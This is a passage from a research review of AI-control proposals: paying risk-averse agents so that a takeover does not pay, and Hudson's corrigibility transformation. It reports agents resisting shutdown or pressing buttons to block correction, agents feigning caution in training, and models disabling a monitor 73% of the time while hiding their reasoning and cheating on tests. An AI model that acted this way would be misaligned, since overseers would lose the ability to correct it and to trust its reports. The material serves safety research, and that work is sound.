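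The agent may also doubt that people will pay. If it thinks they will do so with probability p, and that a takeover would succeed with probability q, it cooperates when p(1 − e^(−αx)) > q. If p is greater than q, this gives

x > (1/α) ln(p/(p − q))

| Chance that people pay | Chance that a takeover succeeds | Smallest sufficient payment, in whole dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | $70 |
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
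| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $471 |
| 50% | 50% | no payment is enough |

For an agent that discounts later payments at 10% a year, $394 now is worth about as much as 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying tens or even thousands of times more, in case designers have misjudged the agent.

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Adding b dollars to every outcome multiplies the distance between each outcome's utility and 1 by e^(−αb), which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. A much higher α would cause a different problem, since the agent would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than work for a 51% chance of $394. With a much lower α, the necessary payment might still be affordable. At a ten-thousandth of the example value, it is about $3.94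 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

### How designers would train it

The simplest method is to offer the agent gambles with real money, reward it for choosing the one with the higher expected utility, and let it spend what it wins. With α = 0.01, a sure $40 has a utility of 0.33 and an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.32, so the agent should take the $40. But it should prefer an even chance of $10 or nothing to a sure $4, because at such small stakes each extra dollar adds almost as much utility as the one before.

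Forethought also proposes paying the agent during ordinary reinforcement learning. The designers keep the reward function they already have and choose each payment so that, leaving out discounting,

u(wealth after) − u(wealth before) = β × reward

where β is a fixed scale. Over a whole task these changes add up to β times the return, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest expected utility. If β is 0.1 and the agent starts with nothing, the first reward of 1 comes with a payment of $10.54, the second with $11.78 and the ninth with about $69. The tenth payment would have to be infinite, so designers must limit the total reward or choose a smaller β.

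Suppose the agent can choose between a certain return of 5, which pays $69 in total, and an even chance of 0 or 9, which pays $115 on average. An agent that wanted as much money as possible would gamble, and training would discourage this because the average return would be only 4.5. But training would not discourage an agent that ignored the money and cared only about the task, since it would take the certain return. The payments therefore discourage one wrong attitude to money without giving the agent a reason to care about money.

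The method also has no effect on attitudes to risk when a task can only succeed or fail, because every agent then prefers the policy most likely to succeed. To address this, Forethought suggests letting the agent bet on its own success.

Reward hacking is still possible under this scheme, because an agent that earns reward by cheating also earns the payments. One reader of *Reward Function Design* claimed otherwise, but Forethought claims only that an agent could learn to cheat and still be averse to risk.

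### Why the agent's other goals might not matter

The payment formula contains two probabilities and α, but nothing about paperclips. Money can buy paperclips or almost anything else an agent might want, so the advocates argue that designers don't need to know what the agent wants.

Forethought also expects risk-aversion training to affect the agent's deeper goals. Suppose an agent values every paperclip equally, knows that each extra dollar buys one more, and acts rationally. It will then value every dollar equally, so training it to be risk-averse must change its goals, its beliefs about money or its rationality. Because false beliefs or irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere, Forethought conjectures that its goals will change.

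But the agent's goals matter more than they appear to from the payment formula. The utility function caps gains at 1 but puts no limit on losses. If an agent wants blue paperclips, hates red ones and can make or prevent one per dollar, 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million. A one-in-100-million chance of them lowers expected utility by 4.85, more than any number of blue paperclips could make up for. An agent that valued only human welfare in this way might refuse an excellent plan because of a tiny risk of disaster. Forethought adds that it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate, and advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

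Payment reduces this danger, because the agent can spend the money to make a catastrophe slightly less bad. However, if an instruction made a very unlikely catastrophe a thousand times more likely, the agent would obey only if it was more than 99.9% sure of receiving and spending its pay in that catastrophe.

The formula also assumes that the agent counts whatever it would gain from a takeover as resources. An agent might want something that no payment can buy, such as a guarantee that nobody will ever modify it. If it valued this separately from wealth, the limit of 1 wouldn't apply. One copy of an agent also may not care about money that goes to another, so Forethought recommends paying each copy.

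### Would the agent believe the offer?

The agent cooperates only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. Forethought suggests that companies actually pay their AIs, publish their commitments and perhaps set up a trust with a legal duty to honour them. Promises of small payments are easier to believe, since the agent knows people can afford them. But companies control almost everything an AI sees, and AIs will probably receive many false offers from developers and users.

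A very capable agent may be too confident of success for payment to deter it from a takeover. A guaranteed payment of $800 gives the example agent a utility of 0.9997, so it would attempt a takeover only if it was more than 99.97% sure of success. If it thought there was only a 90% chance of being paid, it would attempt one whenever it thought its chance of success was above 90%, however much people offered.

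Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to learn from weaker agents first, by paying them to reveal their goals or do safety research. Suppose doing a piece of research would reduce an agent's chance of taking over from 50% to 49%. An agent that valued all resources equally would want almost 2% of the universe as payment, while the example agent would want $1.99.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that cautious agents would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would never get the warning that a failed takeover would provide. The reply was that an agent could provide compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, without the damage a failed takeover would cause. A failed takeover would probably alarm people more than a paid confession would, but counting on a takeover attempt to fail means accepting the risk that it succeeds.

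### Does caution at small stakes carry over to large ones?

Designers can't safely train an agent on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to hope that what it learns from small gambles will generalise. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, used several methods to make a small language model, Qwen3-8B, choose cautiously at low stakes. According to Forethought, this caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. The high-stakes gambles could only be hypothetical, so the experiments didn't test what a model would do with a real opportunity.

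*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's expected value models would give up for certainty. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% when the expected value was $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

By comparison, an agent with α = 0.01 would accept $9.50 instead of an even chance of $20 or nothing, which also means giving up 5% of the expected value. But it would accept $70 instead of an even chance of $20 million or nothing, giving up nearly all of the expected value. A model that matches the target when the expected value is $10 could therefore be far from it when the expected value is $10 million.

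An agent that already wanted power could also pretend to be cautious during training. Forethought hopes that agents will learn risk aversion before they can pretend, and cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Designers could try to remove a misaligned agent's reason for resisting correction instead of rewarding it for cooperating. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes, including shutdown, that people request through an approved channel.

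In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile to reach its target, and crossing may trigger a shutdown request. It can refuse the request or take a detour to press a button that prevents requests. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent has a reason to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to keep going back to the tile until a request comes.

Hudson's transformation deliberately gives the agent a free way to refuse. Each action a has two versions, one that refuses any request and one that accepts it. The new reward is

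R(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts

where Q is the return that the agent predicts under its original goal if it refuses, and δ is a small bonus. The discount factor is 0, so the agent considers only its next reward. With invented values and δ = 1, the choices look like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse | 8 | 8 |
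| Press the button first and refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Press the button first and accept | 6 | 7 |
| Go straight to the target and accept | 2 | 9 |

The reward already treats the agent as safe from shutdown, so the agent never has a reason to take the detour. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. This resembles MONA, except that the agent makes the forecast instead of an overseer.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until a request arrives, the agent achieves its original goal as well as it did before. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself for its own sake, and that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has. It also assumes that every other way of blocking requests has at least a small downside for the agent. If the button were on the direct route and pressing it had no downside, the agent would have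 no reason to avoid pressing it.

The agent also has no reason to tamper with its reward, because the reward arrives after it has chosen an action but before it carries the action out. An extension of the method penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist correction, although designers have to identify which actions would create such agents. A related proposal, the monitorability transformation, is meant to remove an agent's incentive to fool its monitors.

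### What the experiments found

Hudson tested a version of the grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was an approved channel. Each tile sent a request 90% of the time. In the two layouts where the approved tile was active, agents with the new reward accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs. None of the four alternatives reached 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button to disable the approved tile in 63% and 80% of runs.

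In a second grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger a request to change their goal. Agents with the new reward accepted these requests. A large bonus for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful but less well when it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the fruit that triggered requests.

The third experiment gave three language models programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning and would stop them if it noticed the cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and they almost stopped trying to disguise their reasoning. But no model learned the goal from a reward, and the prompt told them to act as if they would disable the monitor "without actually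 disabling the monitor", so the experiment mainly tested whether they followed an instruction.

The models still cheated on 92% of the problems. This is expected, since the method leaves the original goal in place until somebody corrects it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could do serious damage before then.

### Describing a motivation and producing it

The reader who recommended the transformation to Byrnes mentioned two conditions. First, the agent has to follow causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. An agent that treated its choice as evidence of what its earlier selves had chosen might accept a lower reward now, because earlier selves that reasoned this way would have put it in a better position. It would then no longer look only one step ahead. Second, the agent has to pursue reward, which training can encourage but, as Turner argues, doesn't guarantee.

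Byrnes replied that designing a motivation is different from designing a reward function. A reward function has to be code that a computer can run, whereas a motivation is usually described in words. Even a mathematical description tends to skip the difficult step of finding what in the agent's learned model of the world corresponds to a human, an off switch or a person's wishes. And even if designers could turn the description into code, the agent might learn a different goal from it. Byrnes acknowledged that he might need to read Hudson's work more carefully.

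The advocates can answer part of this. Hudson gives an algorithm in which a network chooses an action, decides whether to accept requests, and predicts its return if it refuses. Designers build in the accept-or-refuse choice, so they don't have to find an off switch in the agent's model of the world. For risk aversion, designers can calculate payments from rewards alone, without examining the agent's reasoning. But the agent still has to learn what counts as its wealth and to value it in the right way.

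Hudson also argues that training should encourage corrigible behaviour even in an agent that doesn't pursue reward. Accepting a request always earns more than refusing it, and the agent never gains by giving up reward to avoid one. This is a good reason to expect corrigible behaviour in situations like those in training. But an agent that had learned to value the target itself could accept every request in the grid and still block one elsewhere, if it found a way to do so that training had never covered.
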